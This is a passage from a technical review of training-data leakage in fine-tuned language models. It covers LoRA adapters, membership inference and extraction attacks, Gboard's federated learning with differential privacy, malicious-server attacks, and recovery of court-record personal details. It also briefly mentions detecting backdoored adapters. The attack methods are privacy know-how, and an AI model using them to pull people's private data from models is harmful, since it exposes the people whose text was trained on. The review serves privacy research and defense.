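Differential privacy here bounds the influence of a single record, so it gives weaker protection to a surgeon's name, which can appear in hundreds of records.

Regularization increased the leakage of names from the discharge summaries. It alternated ordinary training steps with steps that discouraged the model from predicting names, and the two goals seem to have conflicted. Without any hint, the resulting model completed names correctly 2,006 times, compared with once for the model without a remedy. These completions covered only 17 different names, so the model was probably repeating a few of them.

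The preference training used 5,636 pairs of passages, one with the names and one with the names masked, and trained the model to favor the masked one. It did not reduce the small Llama's task performance. On the version with eight billion weights, it worked far better than any other method. With the hint, correct completions fell from 48 to 3 and the any-name count fell from 7,564 to 43, while the task score fell from 0.74 to 0.70. The 3 correct completions are also far below the 83 from that model's base version. A model retrained without a given patient's letter would still produce common names by chance, so a score this low means that the training suppressed names in general.

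The unlearning method uses self-distillation. It takes the model's own predictions, lowers the probability of a chosen name, and trains the model to match the altered predictions. The researchers did this for 6,000 names from the discharge summaries, about 20 percent of the total, and then tested the model on other names. Correct completions fell from 45.6 to 29.0, which shows that unlearning some people's names makes the model less likely to output other people's. It does not show that the 6,000 names were removed, which a patient who asked for deletion would want to know. That would require a test on the deleted names themselves, and another after further training, since suppressed text can come back.

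## How much a small adapter gives away: two conflicting findings

The Munich researchers worked mostly with an adapter of only 1.5 million weights. An adapter trained on one person's messages would be similar in size, so it matters how much such a small adapter can leak. Two findings from 2025 seem to conflict. Researchers at the University of Toronto found almost no training text in the output of models with adapters, while a group based mainly at Tsinghua University could often tell which texts an adapter had been trained on.

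### Almost no copied text

Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, on scientific papers posted between January and October 2023. GPT-2 predates these papers, so it cannot have learned them in its original training. For each size, Wang and Li compared full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, with a rank-16 LoRA adapter. They then gave the model only a start-of-text marker, had it write 1,000 samples, and checked these with the plagiarism detector that Zeng and colleagues had used.

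Wang and Li also varied how often each paper appeared in the training data, from once to 20 times, while keeping the total amount of data the same. With full fine-tuning, copying rose with repetition, and at 20 appearances more than half of the samples paraphrased a training text. With the adapter, copying stayed near zero throughout. Larger models also copied more under full fine-tuning but not with an adapter. They tested repetition only on the smallest GPT-2 and compared the four model sizes only with each text appearing ten times, so they did not cover every combination of size and repetition.

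A plagiarism detector can miss a loose resemblance, so they also scored how close each sample was in meaning to the nearest training text, where 1 is a perfect match and 0.8 a strong one. Full fine-tuning produced near-perfect matches once each text appeared five times. Most samples from the adapter models scored around 0.4 to 0.5, even when each text appeared 20 times. The pattern held on a newer model, the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, fine-tuned on patients' questions and doctors' answers. Fewer than five samples scored above 0.8.

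In *Evaluating Memorization in Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, a 2025 workshop paper, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin likewise concluded that building personalized models with adapters and similar methods carries lower privacy risks than standard fine-tuning. They ran an extraction attack on three models and two datasets, repeating each test three to five times. They also warned developers of new methods that certain design choices unexpectedly increased memorization. In federated learning, *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* reports up to a tenfold reduction in memorization.

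The near-zero figure does not rule out leakage. If none of 1,000 samples copies training text, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. Someone with the adapter on their own computer can generate a million samples, and at that rate about 3,000 of them would contain training text. Wang and Li also note that stronger attacks might extract more.

The results also depend on how leakage is measured. In 2022, Mireshghallah and colleagues used membership inference to compare ways of fine-tuning and found that changing only a model's final layer leaked the most. Wang and Li tried a similar way of fine-tuning, and their plagiarism detector found essentially nothing.

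### Recognizing a text that went into the adapter

Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, studied membership inference by an attacker who has the adapter file and the base model. The base model is public, and the description published with the adapter usually names it.

The researchers trained rank-4 adapters for Llama 2, a Meta model with seven billion weights. They used 10,000 news articles, 10,000 chatbot conversations and 8,000 medical exam questions, and went through each dataset three times. They then ran fifteen membership inference attacks on 512 training texts and 512 held-out texts from the same source. Each attack scores every text, and a higher score means the text is more likely to have been in the training data.

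The *AUC* (area under the curve) is the probability that an attack scores a randomly chosen training text higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation of the two groups gives 1. The best attack on Llama 2 reached 0.765 on the news articles, 0.721 on the conversations and 0.775 on the exam questions.

The simplest attack picks out the texts with the lowest loss. But some texts are easy to predict even for a model that never trained on them, so Ran and colleagues compare the adapted model with the base model:

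score(x) = L_base(x) − L_adapted(x)

Here L is the average loss per token on the text x. The score is high if fine-tuning made this particular text much easier to predict. Suppose an attacker has someone's personal adapter and two messages, with these invented losses:

| Message | Base model | Adapted model | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Happy birthday, hope you have a lovely day" (not in the training data) | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
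| "Dr Okafor moved the biopsy to Thursday" (in the training data) | 4.6 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

The birthday message has a lower loss under the adapted model because it is easy for any model to predict, so ranking by that loss alone wrongly identifies it as the training text. The drop in loss from fine-tuning correctly identifies the biopsy message. Fine-tuning made each token of the biopsy message about 4.5 times as probable on average (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5), but each token of the birthday message only 1.2 times as probable. For this pair, the AUC is 0 when ranking by the adapted model's loss and 1 when ranking by the drop.

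On real data the gain was smaller. Comparing losses with the base model raised the AUC from 0.648 to 0.705 on the news articles, from 0.530 to 0.583 on the conversations and from 0.600 to 0.609 on the exam questions. The three headline figures come from a more refined attack, which also compares losses with the base model but uses only the tokens that were hardest for the model to predict.

The base model is a weak control, which mattered for the Munich name counts, but this does not inflate these AUCs. The texts left out of training came from the same datasets as the training texts, so an adapter that had learned only the format would have made both sets easier to predict. Ran and colleagues also tried other reference models, including one fine-tuned on a different collection of news, and the base model generally worked better.

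An AUC of 0.775 still leaves an attacker far from certain about any one text. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an attacker who wrongly flagged one in every 100 texts from outside the training data would catch only about one training text in ten. If that attacker checked 1,000 texts, 10 of them from the training data, they would flag about 11 and be right about only one. The attack is more useful to someone who has a few likely candidates than to someone searching a large collection.

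### What each attacker needs

The two studies measure different abilities, so both can be right. Wang and Li's attacker knows nothing about the training data and hopes that the model will reproduce some of it. Someone who borrows a phone with a personal adapter on it, or a customer of an app whose adapter was trained on other customers' text, is in a similar position. They see only the model's answers, and Wang and Li's results suggest that they would be unlikely to come across another person's message by chance.

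Ran and colleagues assume an attacker who has the adapter file and a specific text they suspect was in its training data. For example, if a company gave each employee an adapter trained on their email and someone leaked a memo, the company could compare how far each adapter lowers the loss on the memo to guess who had received or written it. A former partner with an old backup of someone's adapter could check whether a particular message had passed through that person's account. Neither attacker needs the model to write anything, but both need the exact probabilities of the tokens in the text, which ordinary users of a hosted chatbot do not get.

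An attacker who has the adapter file can combine these abilities by generating many samples, then using the comparison with the base model to pick out those that are probably real. Short secrets can be extracted by membership inference alone, without sampling. A four-digit door code has only 10,000 possible values, so the attacker can score all of them and see which one scores highest.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured how well such secrets survive in an adapter. They trained a rank-4 adapter for a small Qwen model on 2,000 questions about made-up personnel records and planted some secret eight-digit numbers among them. Before training, the odds of guessing one of these numbers were about 1 in 90 million. Their results, converted to odds, show how strongly repetition matters for a typical number:

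| Times the number appeared in the training data | Probability the adapted model gave it |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | about 1 in 180 |
| 16 | about 1 in 6 |

These probabilities come from prompting the model directly for the number. Wang and Li saw no effect of repetition on adapters, but they did not test for any particular text. In this setup, a bank account number is therefore fairly safe if someone sends it once to a new tenant, but not if they send it to every tenant.

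### Training length, rank and layers

Training length made the largest difference in Ran and colleagues' experiments. After ten passes through the data instead of three, the best AUC approached 1, especially for Llama 2. By then, the models predicted new text worse than they had earlier in training, so the researchers chose three passes as the realistic setting. Wang and Li also trained for ten passes and still found almost no copying. It can therefore be easy to tell whether a text was in a model's training data even when the model rarely recites that data without help.

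A low-rank adapter can still store a lot of text. Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences, which a model can predict only by storing them, and found that adapters can store between 2 and 3.4 bits per weight. At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with 4.2 million weights, the size worked out earlier for 64 matrices at rank 8, could hold about 1 MB, twice the size of five thousand short messages. Storage grew slightly faster than rank, so an adapter of rank 16 held more than 16 times as much as one of rank 1.

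Attack success on real text doesn't rise with rank in the same way. Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, a thesis at PSL University, fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 3,000 short descriptions of side effects from medical case reports. Raising the rank from 1 to 4 increased the attack's AUC from 0.80 to 0.83 for the type of matrix that leaked most, and the AUC stopped rising at around rank 50. This is probably because even a small adapter has more capacity than it needs to fit the training data. Choosing a lower rank is therefore a poor way to protect a person's data.

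The choice of layers had a larger effect. A language model alternates between *attention* layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and *feed-forward* layers, which process each position separately. Ran and colleagues used the news articles to train adapters of about the same size on different parts of Llama 2. An adapter on the feed-forward layers alone gave an AUC of 0.755, nearly as high as one on all layers, while an adapter on the attention layers alone gave about 0.60. Tan and colleagues likewise found that feed-forward adapters stored 1.5 times as much as attention adapters on a very small model and more than four times as much on a Qwen model.

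This accounts for some of the disagreement, because Wang and Li put their adapters only on attention layers. They also used GPT-2, the least vulnerable of the three models that Ran and colleagues attacked. Ran and colleagues' best attack on GPT-2 with an adapter on only its attention layers reached about 0.57, not much better than guessing. Wang and Li's model and type of adapter therefore leak relatively little under either test.

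But attention-only adapters are not always safe. All of Savine's adapters were on attention layers, and the AUC ranged from 0.68 to 0.83 depending on which matrices they changed. Savine's descriptions were short, about 25 words each, and there were fewer of them than in Ran and colleagues' datasets. Both may have contributed to the higher AUCs.

Savine also gives an example of actual extraction. One sentence about drug interactions appeared 16 times in the training data. Given its first half, a model with a rank-1 adapter wrote the second half word for word when it almost always chose the most probable token. With more randomness, it matched only a fifth of the second half. The sentence came from published medical literature, so the base model may have known part of it already.

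### Which defenses worked

Ran and colleagues tested four defenses on Llama 2. The table shows the AUC of the best attack in each case.

| Defense | News articles | Conversations | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the standard settings | 0.765 | 0.721 | 0.775 |
| Heavy dropout (95 percent) | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.691 |
| Leaving out two feed-forward matrices | 0.620 | 0.628 | 0.654 |
| Weight decay (strongest setting) | 0.766 | 0.721 | 0.777 |
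| Differential privacy (weakest setting) | 0.539 | 0.525 | 0.527 |

*Dropout* switches off a random share of the adapter's signals at each training step, which makes it harder for the adapter to fit individual examples. Raising this share from the standard 5 percent to 95 percent barely reduced how well the model predicted new text. Wang and Li also found that dropout made a model's output less similar to its training text, often without making the model less useful. Of these defenses, dropout reduces performance the least, and studies on both sides of the disagreement provide evidence for it.

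Leaving two of the three feed-forward matrices out of the adapter worked about as well. This change had little effect on performance on news and conversations but moderately reduced performance on the medical questions, perhaps because those layers hold some of the medical knowledge the model needed to adapt. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, had no effect.

Differential privacy made every attack almost no better than guessing. But it made the models noticeably worse even at the weakest privacy setting, and training took 7 to 31 times as long. Hong and colleagues, however, found that weak differential privacy stopped existing extraction attacks without much loss of quality. The two findings on privacy are compatible because membership inference is harder to prevent than extraction. The disagreement about quality probably comes from differences in the models and training settings,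 which also made a large difference in the Munich tests.

Another option is to leave the model's weights unchanged and train only a short sequence of numbers that the software places before each prompt. On the news articles, the best attack on a Llama 2 model adapted this way reached only 0.546. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization* (2025) likewise finds that such methods leak less to membership inference than LoRA. In Tan and colleagues' test, a trained prompt also stored only about a sixteenth as much as a LoRA adapter of the same size, so it may learn less about the user.

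### Getting text from the difference between two models

If comparison with the base model helps an attacker recognize a text, it might also help the attacker find one. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) ran the adapted and base models together and, at each step, favored the tokens that fine-tuning had made more probable. Like Wang and Li, they started from almost nothing and assumed no knowledge of the training data, but their method recovered exact drug names, vote counts and measurements from LoRA adapters.

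They tested adapters that other researchers had trained on five sets of false facts, using four models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Another language model graded the recovered text from 1 to 5, and a 4 required at least two specific details from the training data. The method averaged 4 or more in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and fact set. Without the comparison to the base model, the average for the largest model fell from 3.49 to 1.82. Wang and Li may have recovered so little with near-empty prompts partly because they did not make this comparison.

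The training data also made the task easier, because each set consisted of artificial documents that kept repeating the same few facts, whereas a person's messages cover many subjects and mention most things once. One accidental result may be the most relevant to personal data. The program that generated the documents repeatedly included the same fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared in between 25 and 56 percent of the documents in four of the sets. She also appeared in the text that the researchers recovered from all of the models. Someone's partner or boss could recur in their messages in much the same way. However, Rodriguez appeared in about half of the text recovered from the models trained on the fifth set, although only 0.5 percent of its documents mentioned her. The frequency of a name in recovered text is therefore not a reliable guide to its frequency in the training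 data.

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, instead trained an extra adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe what it has learned. When a model had been fine-tuned on 100 invented news stories about one event, the adapter made it summarize the event well, but not reproduce the stories' wording. An adapter trained to name hidden topics was useless for summarizing news, so an attacker would need to train one on many examples similar to the target. For a personal adapter, even a correct summary such as "messages about cancer treatment" would be a serious leak.

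These methods all run the model. Reading text directly from an adapter's weights has been much less successful. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicted an adapter's general attributes and performance from its weights alone, but did not try to recover the training text. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried to translate the weight changes of three adapters, trained on a text game about household tasks, directly into words. For every adapter, most of the game's command words appeared at the top of some word list, so the words did not show what any one adapter had learned.

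In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model tried to identify adapters with a hidden malicious behavior. It found none of 48 when given a summary of their weights, but 41 of 48 when given a comparison of their outputs with the base model's. The summary mainly covered feed-forward layers, which those adapters did not change, so a better summary might reveal more. For now, someone who steals an adapter file learns most by comparing the base model's outputs with and without it.

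### Adapters trained on one person's messages

No one appears to have published a test of an adapter trained on one real person's private messages or notes. Wang and Li used public papers and medical questions from many patients, Ran and colleagues used public datasets, and Tan and colleagues used invented secrets. Hong and colleagues write about personalized models, but they too used general datasets.

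Personal data would probably leak more than these datasets, for several reasons. A person may have only a few thousand messages, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that a small dataset raises the risk. The same names, addresses and account numbers recur, and Tan and colleagues found that repetition made secrets much easier to recover. The attacker is also more likely to be someone who knows the user and can make good guesses. On the other hand, many messages are too short to provide much signal for an attack. "OK, see you at six" contains few tokens, and most of them are easy to predict.

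A direct test would be fairly simple. A volunteer could randomly hold out some messages and train the adapter on the rest, and researchers could then measure how well an attacker tells the two groups apart. The held-out messages would have to come from the same person, so that the test does not mistake a learned writing style for memorization. The volunteer could also list private facts in advance, with the number of times each appears, so that the researchers could check which ones the adapter reveals. Using the messages would not require an institution's permission, as using hospital records would, although the people who wrote to the volunteer should have a say.

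## Gboard: learning from typing on phones without collecting it

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, trains language models on private messages typed by millions of people, a far larger scale than any personal adapter. Google then installs these models on other people's phones. Unlike SwiftKey's lists of phrases, Gboard's neural networks contain no entries that Google could search for and delete. Google therefore has to keep private text off its servers during training and out of the finished weights, and a method that achieves one may not help with the other.

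### One round of training

Gboard's models suggest the next word, finish phrases and correct typing errors. Each model serves one language in one region, such as Portuguese in Brazil. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights, about as many as a small LoRA adapter, and dictionaries of 10,000 to 30,000 words. Google first trains each model on public web pages, then uses federated learning to train it on what people type.

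Google's white paper by Zhang, Ramage and colleagues (2023), *Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, explains how a training round works. The server selects a group of available phones, meaning phones that are charging, on Wi-Fi and not in use. Each phone downloads the current model and trains it further on the text stored on that phone. The phone then sends back only its update. The server averages the updates and adds the average to the model:

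θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + (1/m)(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₘ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights at the start of round t, Δᵢ for the update from phone i, and m for the number of phones, typically about 6,500. If three phones would change a weight by +0.03, −0.01 and +0.01, the server changes it by their average, +0.01. The next round starts from the new weights with a different group of phones. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, Google tests the model on some users and then releases it.

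Gboard users take part unless they switch the feature off, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. Under this design their text stays on the phone, but an update is millions of numbers computed from perhaps a few hundred short sentences, so it could easily hold enough information to recover them.

### Recovering words from an update

*Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) showed that it does. The attacker in the paper has the model that the server sent out and the update that one phone returned. The server's operator has both. Other Gboard users can have the model, which every phone in a round downloads, but not another phone's update. The attacker only examines what arrives and does not interfere with the training.

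The model's last layer contains one number for each word in the dictionary, which makes that word more or less likely overall. Training on a user's text tends to raise the numbers for words the user typed and lower the rest, so the direction of each change indicates whether the word was in the text. To find the order of the words, Suliman and Leith had the phone's version of the model generate sentences using only the recovered words, then kept the sentences whose probability training had increased most. Ran and colleagues used the same kind of comparison to identify an adapter's training texts.

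The researchers extracted the real next-word model from the Gboard app and produced their own updates by training it on 16 to 256 four-word messages from a public collection of American texts. They did not intercept anyone's updates. They scored word recovery by combining the share of typed words the attack found with the share of its finds that were correct. They give the results as charts, without a single summary figure. The score stayed high for every number of messages and every length of training they tried. In a worked example with a six-word sentence, the attack found all six words and no others.

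Recovering whole sentences was harder. It worked best when the phone made 50 to 1,000 training passes over its text, but the training algorithm that Xu and colleagues published makes only one. After a single pass, the reconstructions were good only some of the time, and only if the attacker first magnified the update. The attack is therefore strong evidence that an update from Gboard, as Google ran it, reveals which words a person typed, but weaker evidence that it reveals complete messages.

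A list of words can be damaging if it includes "biopsy" or "divorce". However, the attacked model's dictionary had only 9,502 entries, and the model treated every other word as "unknown". From "mum's door code is 4417", an attacker would probably learn that the user had written about a door code, but not the code itself.

Adding noise to the update before it left the phone did not help much, because noise strong enough to stop the attack also seriously degraded the model.

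### Hiding individual updates

Google had been working on defenses before this attack, and its 2023 white paper does not mention the attack. The first defense is organizational. A separate team runs the federated learning service, which does not log individual updates or give anyone access to them, and discards network addresses before averaging the updates. People outside Google had no practical way to check this.

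*Secure aggregation* uses cryptography to let the server compute the sum of the phones' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose phone A's update is 3 and phone B's is 5. The phones agree on a random number, say 57. A adds it and sends 60, while B subtracts it and sends −52. The server adds the two messages and gets the correct sum, 8, but neither message alone reveals the phone's update. In practice, the phones do this for every weight and in much larger groups.

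Suliman and Leith wrote that Gboard did not use secure aggregation at the time. They also doubted that it would help, since Google would run both the server and the system that tells phones whose keys to trust. A dishonest operator could invent fake participants and subtract their known contributions from the total. Zhang and colleagues accept that secure aggregation protects users only if the server follows the protocol and enough of the phones behave honestly. In June 2023, Google released its first language model trained with both secure aggregation and formal differential privacy, for US English, though secure aggregation slowed training noticeably. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that by February 2024 Google had released more than 30 Gboard models with formal privacy guarantees, but had used secure aggregation for only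 two of them.

### When the server tampers with the model

Two attacks from 2026 show how much depends on the server being honest. Both target the joint fine-tuning of adapters, not Gboard. In each, the server secretly alters the model it sends to clients so that their updates carry their text.

*From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroImprint, an attack that works even with secure aggregation switched on. The attack requires a server that can send the victim a different adapter from the one it sends everyone else, and that has some text similar to the victim's. In simulations with ten clients, it reconstructed 53 to 80 percent of the victim's 800 training texts, depending on the model and the data. With the optimizer that developers most often use for fine-tuning, the reconstructions kept the meaning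 but got some words wrong. Recovery fell to as little as 25 percent when the server's text came from a different source. The altered adapter barely affected the model's accuracy, so clients would have had little reason to suspect it.

Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) attack LoRA adapters in *MineGrad*. They assume that the server can alter both the base model and the adapter, and they do not try to keep the model useful. When a client trained on a single 16-token text, the attack recovered it almost perfectly from most of the models they tested. When the client trained on 64 texts at once, the attack recovered 42 to 52 percent of the tokens.

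Google provides both the model and the server for Gboard, so users who rely on secure aggregation must still trust Google not to do this. The noise that protects the finished model does not protect against this, because the server adds it only after the updates arrive.

### Limiting what one person can change

Secure aggregation doesn't change the average, so a rare phrase that influences it can end up in the finished model, from which strangers may be able to extract it. Google limits this risk by clipping updates and adding noise.

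*Clipping* caps the size of each update. Write ‖Δ‖ for the length of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the length exceeds a limit C, the phone shrinks all the entries in proportion:

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖)

The server then adds random noise to the sum of the clipped updates, with a standard deviation, or typical size, of zC on each weight. For the models that Xu and colleagues describe, z was 7 and each round had at least 6,500 phones. One phone can move the sum by at most C, a seventh of the typical noise, but 6,500 phones pushing in the same direction could move it by 6,500C, more than 900 times the typical noise. The model can therefore learn a new spelling that thousands of people use, while the noise should hide one family's door code.

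A phone that took part in every training round could repeatedly push the model in the same direction. Google therefore makes each phone wait, often for several days, before it can contribute again. For the Spanish model in Spain, lengthening the wait from one day to six gave a stronger privacy guarantee. The model's suggestions also became slightly better, partly because the new version was first trained on public web text.

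### The formal guarantee

Let D be the text on all the participating phones, and D′ the same collection with the contributions of one phone replaced by zeros. M is the whole training process, including its random noise, and S is any set of possible results. The process has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair D and D′, in either order, and for every S,

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) in S] + δ

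Suppose that training without this user's phone has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that completes "mum's door code is" with "4417", by a lucky guess. The user's text can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million with ε = 1, since e¹ ≈ 2.7, and about 3 in 1,000 with ε = 8, since e⁸ ≈ 3,000. Google sets δ at 10⁻¹⁰, which adds almost nothing in either case.

The guarantee also limits membership inference. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that someone's phone took part, examining the model can raise this to at most 73 percent at ε = 1. At ε = 8, the limit is 99.97 percent.

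The table shows some of the budgets Google has published, all with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The last column is e^ε, the largest factor by which one phone's data can multiply a probability.

| Next-word model | Year | ε | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish in Spain, first version | 2022 | 8.9 | 7,300 |
| Portuguese in Portugal | 2023 | 13.69 | 880,000 |
| US English, with secure aggregation | 2023 | 4.49 | 89 |
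| Spanish in Spain, later version | 2024 | 3.42 | 31 |
| Portuguese in Brazil | 2024 | 0.994 | 2.7 |

Population size explains much of the difference between the two Portuguese models. Google estimated that about 0.8 million phones were available in Portugal and 16.6 million in Brazil. With more phones, each one needs to take part less often. The Brazilian model used more than 12,000 phones per round, and no phone took part more than twice in 2,000 rounds.

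Xu and Zhang describe ε = 10 as a "reasonable" guarantee for machine learning and ε = 1 as a strong one. Because ε = 10 allows a factor of 22,000, the formula alone gives a user little reassurance. But that factor is a worst-case limit, and actual leakage can be far lower. Xu and Zhang cite research that tested models by attacking them, which suggests that the models are more private than the formula implies. Ran and colleagues found that attacks on adapters did little better than guessing, even under their weakest differential privacy setting. At high values of ε, the evidence that a model is safe therefore comes from tests rather than from the guarantee.

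The unit of protection also matters. The guarantee for Gboard's language models covers everything on one phone, so a person who types on a phone and a tablet gets a weaker guarantee, with ε up to twice as large. When Google looked for new words to add to the US English dictionary, it protected each contributed word instead. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports an ε of 0.315 for this search, lower than for any of the language models, but each user could contribute up to 60 words. Applying the bound 60 times gives an ε of 18.9 for all of one user's contributed words.

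The guarantee does not cover personal details on the public web pages used in the first stage of training, or the small leaks that may occur when engineers compare several versions and choose one. It also assumes that Google's server actually adds the noise.

### From trusted servers to secure hardware

In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google (2024) named checking the server's privacy guarantees as a key remaining challenge. Google's solution is the *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator and can prove to other devices which program it is running. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes the first such system Google announced, which analyzes typing. According to InfoQ (2025), the system took over the search for new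 words in more than 900 languages.

The language models took longer to move away from a trusted server. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, all of Gboard's released models that had learned from user data had used federated learning with differential privacy. That system still relied on a trusted server.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) describes the successor to this system, which Google already uses to train Gboard models. Phones no longer do any training. Each phone encrypts its training data, attaches a policy that lists the exact programs allowed to process it, and uploads it. A key service running in secure hardware gives the decryption key only to those programs, which also run in secure hardware. There they train the model, clip the contributions and add the noise. Google publishes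 the policies and the code in a public log. Outsiders can use the log to check how the noise works, and phones check it before they upload. The server no longer sends phones a model to train, so nobody can get at their text by altering that model.

Text now leaves the phones, though in encrypted form. In June 2026, Google still told users on its help page that federated learning "doesn't send the text you speak or type to Google". For models trained in the new way, that is true only in the sense that Google's staff should be unable to read the text it receives.

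Having all the data in one place makes training more efficient. The old system could use only the phones available at a given moment. For a Japanese model, it reached 8.5 million phones in 38 days, while the new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days. The new system can also spread each phone's contributions as far apart as possible. In one comparison of English models, it used each phone at most three times in 5,000 rounds instead of eight, so it needed much less noise for the same privacy guarantee.

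Google then tested English models on groups of 3.5 million devices. People typed as fast and corrected as many words with the best new model as with the existing one. Daly and colleagues use another scale for the privacy budget, *zero-concentrated differential privacy*, and report that it fell from 0.641 to 0.215. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this is equivalent to ε falling from about 7.5 to about 4.1. The budget fell to about a third of its earlier size, but the largest factor, e^ε, fell from about 1,800 to about 60.

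Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current secure hardware has known weaknesses, such as that an operator may learn something by observing a program from outside while it runs. Google's operator can also see which encrypted uploads each round uses, but not their contents. The keys expire after a set period, such as 30 days, but the system enforces this only on a best-effort basis. So far the system has trained models of up to 10 million weights, far smaller than the models behind chat assistants. Under the new design, users have to trust chip makers and outsiders who actually read the published code, instead of Google's internal rules. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't prove that nobody can read the text.

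### Does such a model need deletion?

Gboard's "Delete learned words and data" button clears what the keyboard has saved on the phone, but it does not change the shared models that the phone has already helped to train. One argument that this is acceptable is based on differential privacy.

In the formula, M(D′) is the model that Google would get by training again without one user's phone, which is also what exact unlearning aims to produce. Training is random, so two runs never give identical weights, and exact unlearning can require only that the possible results have the same probabilities. If ε and δ were both zero, the existing model would meet that standard for every user before anyone asked for deletion. If ε is small, it comes close, and nobody has to run a removal procedure or even know who took part. By this reasoning, a model with differential privacy has already undergone approximate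 unlearning for each of its users.

The argument works well for one person and a model like the Brazilian one, because whatever someone could learn about that person by studying the model, they could have learned almost as easily from a model trained without the person's data. The same argument proves almost nothing for the Portuguese model, which has an ε of 13.69. That model may hardly depend on any one user, but Google would have to show this with tests, as it would for any other method of unlearning.

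The argument also weakens when many people ask to leave. Removing k people means applying the guarantee k times, once for each step from the full data to the data without all of them:

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D₍₋ₖ₎) in S] + (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) · δ

D₍₋ₖ₎ is the data without those k people. The table shows how quickly the factor e^(kε) grows.

| People removed | ε = 0.994 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
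| 1 | 2.7 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 8.9 million |
| 10 | 21,000 | 5.5 × 10³⁴ |

Even under the strongest guarantee in Google's list, including ten people's data could raise the probability of a result from one in a million to 2 percent. At ε = 8, the bound for ten people is above 1, so it doesn't limit the probability.

These are again worst cases, in which all ten people push the model in the same direction. Ten unrelated people among 16.6 million phones would probably leave no detectable trace. But people who ask for deletion together are often connected. A family may all have typed the same address, or the members of a small religious group may share expressions that nobody else uses. Removing one member's data could make little difference to the model, because the others' phones contain the same text. If they all leave, the model may still contain the text they shared, and the guarantee for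 a single person does not prevent that.

If 1 percent of Brazilian users, about 166,000 people, asked to leave, only retraining could produce a model that demonstrably did not depend on them. Google's new system makes retraining easier. Training the English model took three weeks instead of two months, and because the decryption keys expire, Google has to train later models on newer uploads. The next model would not use data from people who had switched the feature off, although the old one would stay in use until Google replaced it.

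None of this can help with a model personalized for a single user. If D contains only that person's text, M(D′) is the base model. A small ε would require the personalized model to be almost indistinguishable from the base model, so it could not have learned anything useful about its owner. A model that a few institutions train together has nearly the same problem. With the noise Google used for Gboard, 6,500 phones that send the same change produce a signal more than 900 times the size of the noise, while ten hospitals would produce a signal only 1.4 times its size.

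## Recovering one institution's data from a jointly fine-tuned model

When a few courts or hospitals train a model together, each receives the shared model after every round and can query it on its own computers as often as it likes. Two experiments from 2025 measured what such a participant could learn about the others without tampering with the training or intercepting anyone's update. One group reported recovering up to 56.6 percent of another participant's personal details, while the other found that a model completed about 1.5 percent of messages almost perfectly.

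### Personal details from Chinese court records

In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five clients that trained adapters on Chinese legal texts for ten rounds. The texts include judgments that give the parties' names, birthdays and addresses. GPT-4o labelled the personal details, and students checked a sample of the labels.

One client acted as the attacker and another as the victim. The attacker prompted the shared model with the passages that come just before personal details in its own records, then collected the continuations. It needed no knowledge of the victim's records, because judgments tend to introduce people in similar ways.

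The researchers counted only details "exclusive" to the victim, meaning those that did not occur in the attacker's records. They also removed details that began alike, because an answer counted as a hit if it started with the detail. As written, this rule would let only one detail start with any given character, which would eliminate nearly all birthdays, so they probably removed only details that formed the beginning of longer ones. The final list had 8,870 details. The researchers did not compare it with the other three clients' records, so a detail on the list could have come from one of those clients instead of the victim.

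With about 71,000 prompts and 15 answers to each, the attack found between 19.7 and 30.7 percent of the list, depending on the model. The 56.6 percent figure comes from a much wider search on Qwen1-8B, a model with eight billion weights. The attacker first trained its own copy further to complete such passages with personal details, which added less than half a percentage point. It then collected 45 million answers to about 3 million prompts and found 5,018 of the details, or about one new detail for every 9,000 answers. A real attacker would have no list to check which details were correct.

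The attack recovered names, addresses and birthdays most often, and never recovered medication records. Only exact matches counted, and a model rarely reproduces a long description word for word. Short details are also the easiest to match by chance. Eighty years contain only about 29,000 dates, and a date counted if it matched any birthday on the list, even if the model attached it to the wrong person.

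### What the base model already produced

Hu and colleagues ran the same attack on the base models, which had not been jointly fine-tuned. The table shows how many of the 8,870 details each version produced.

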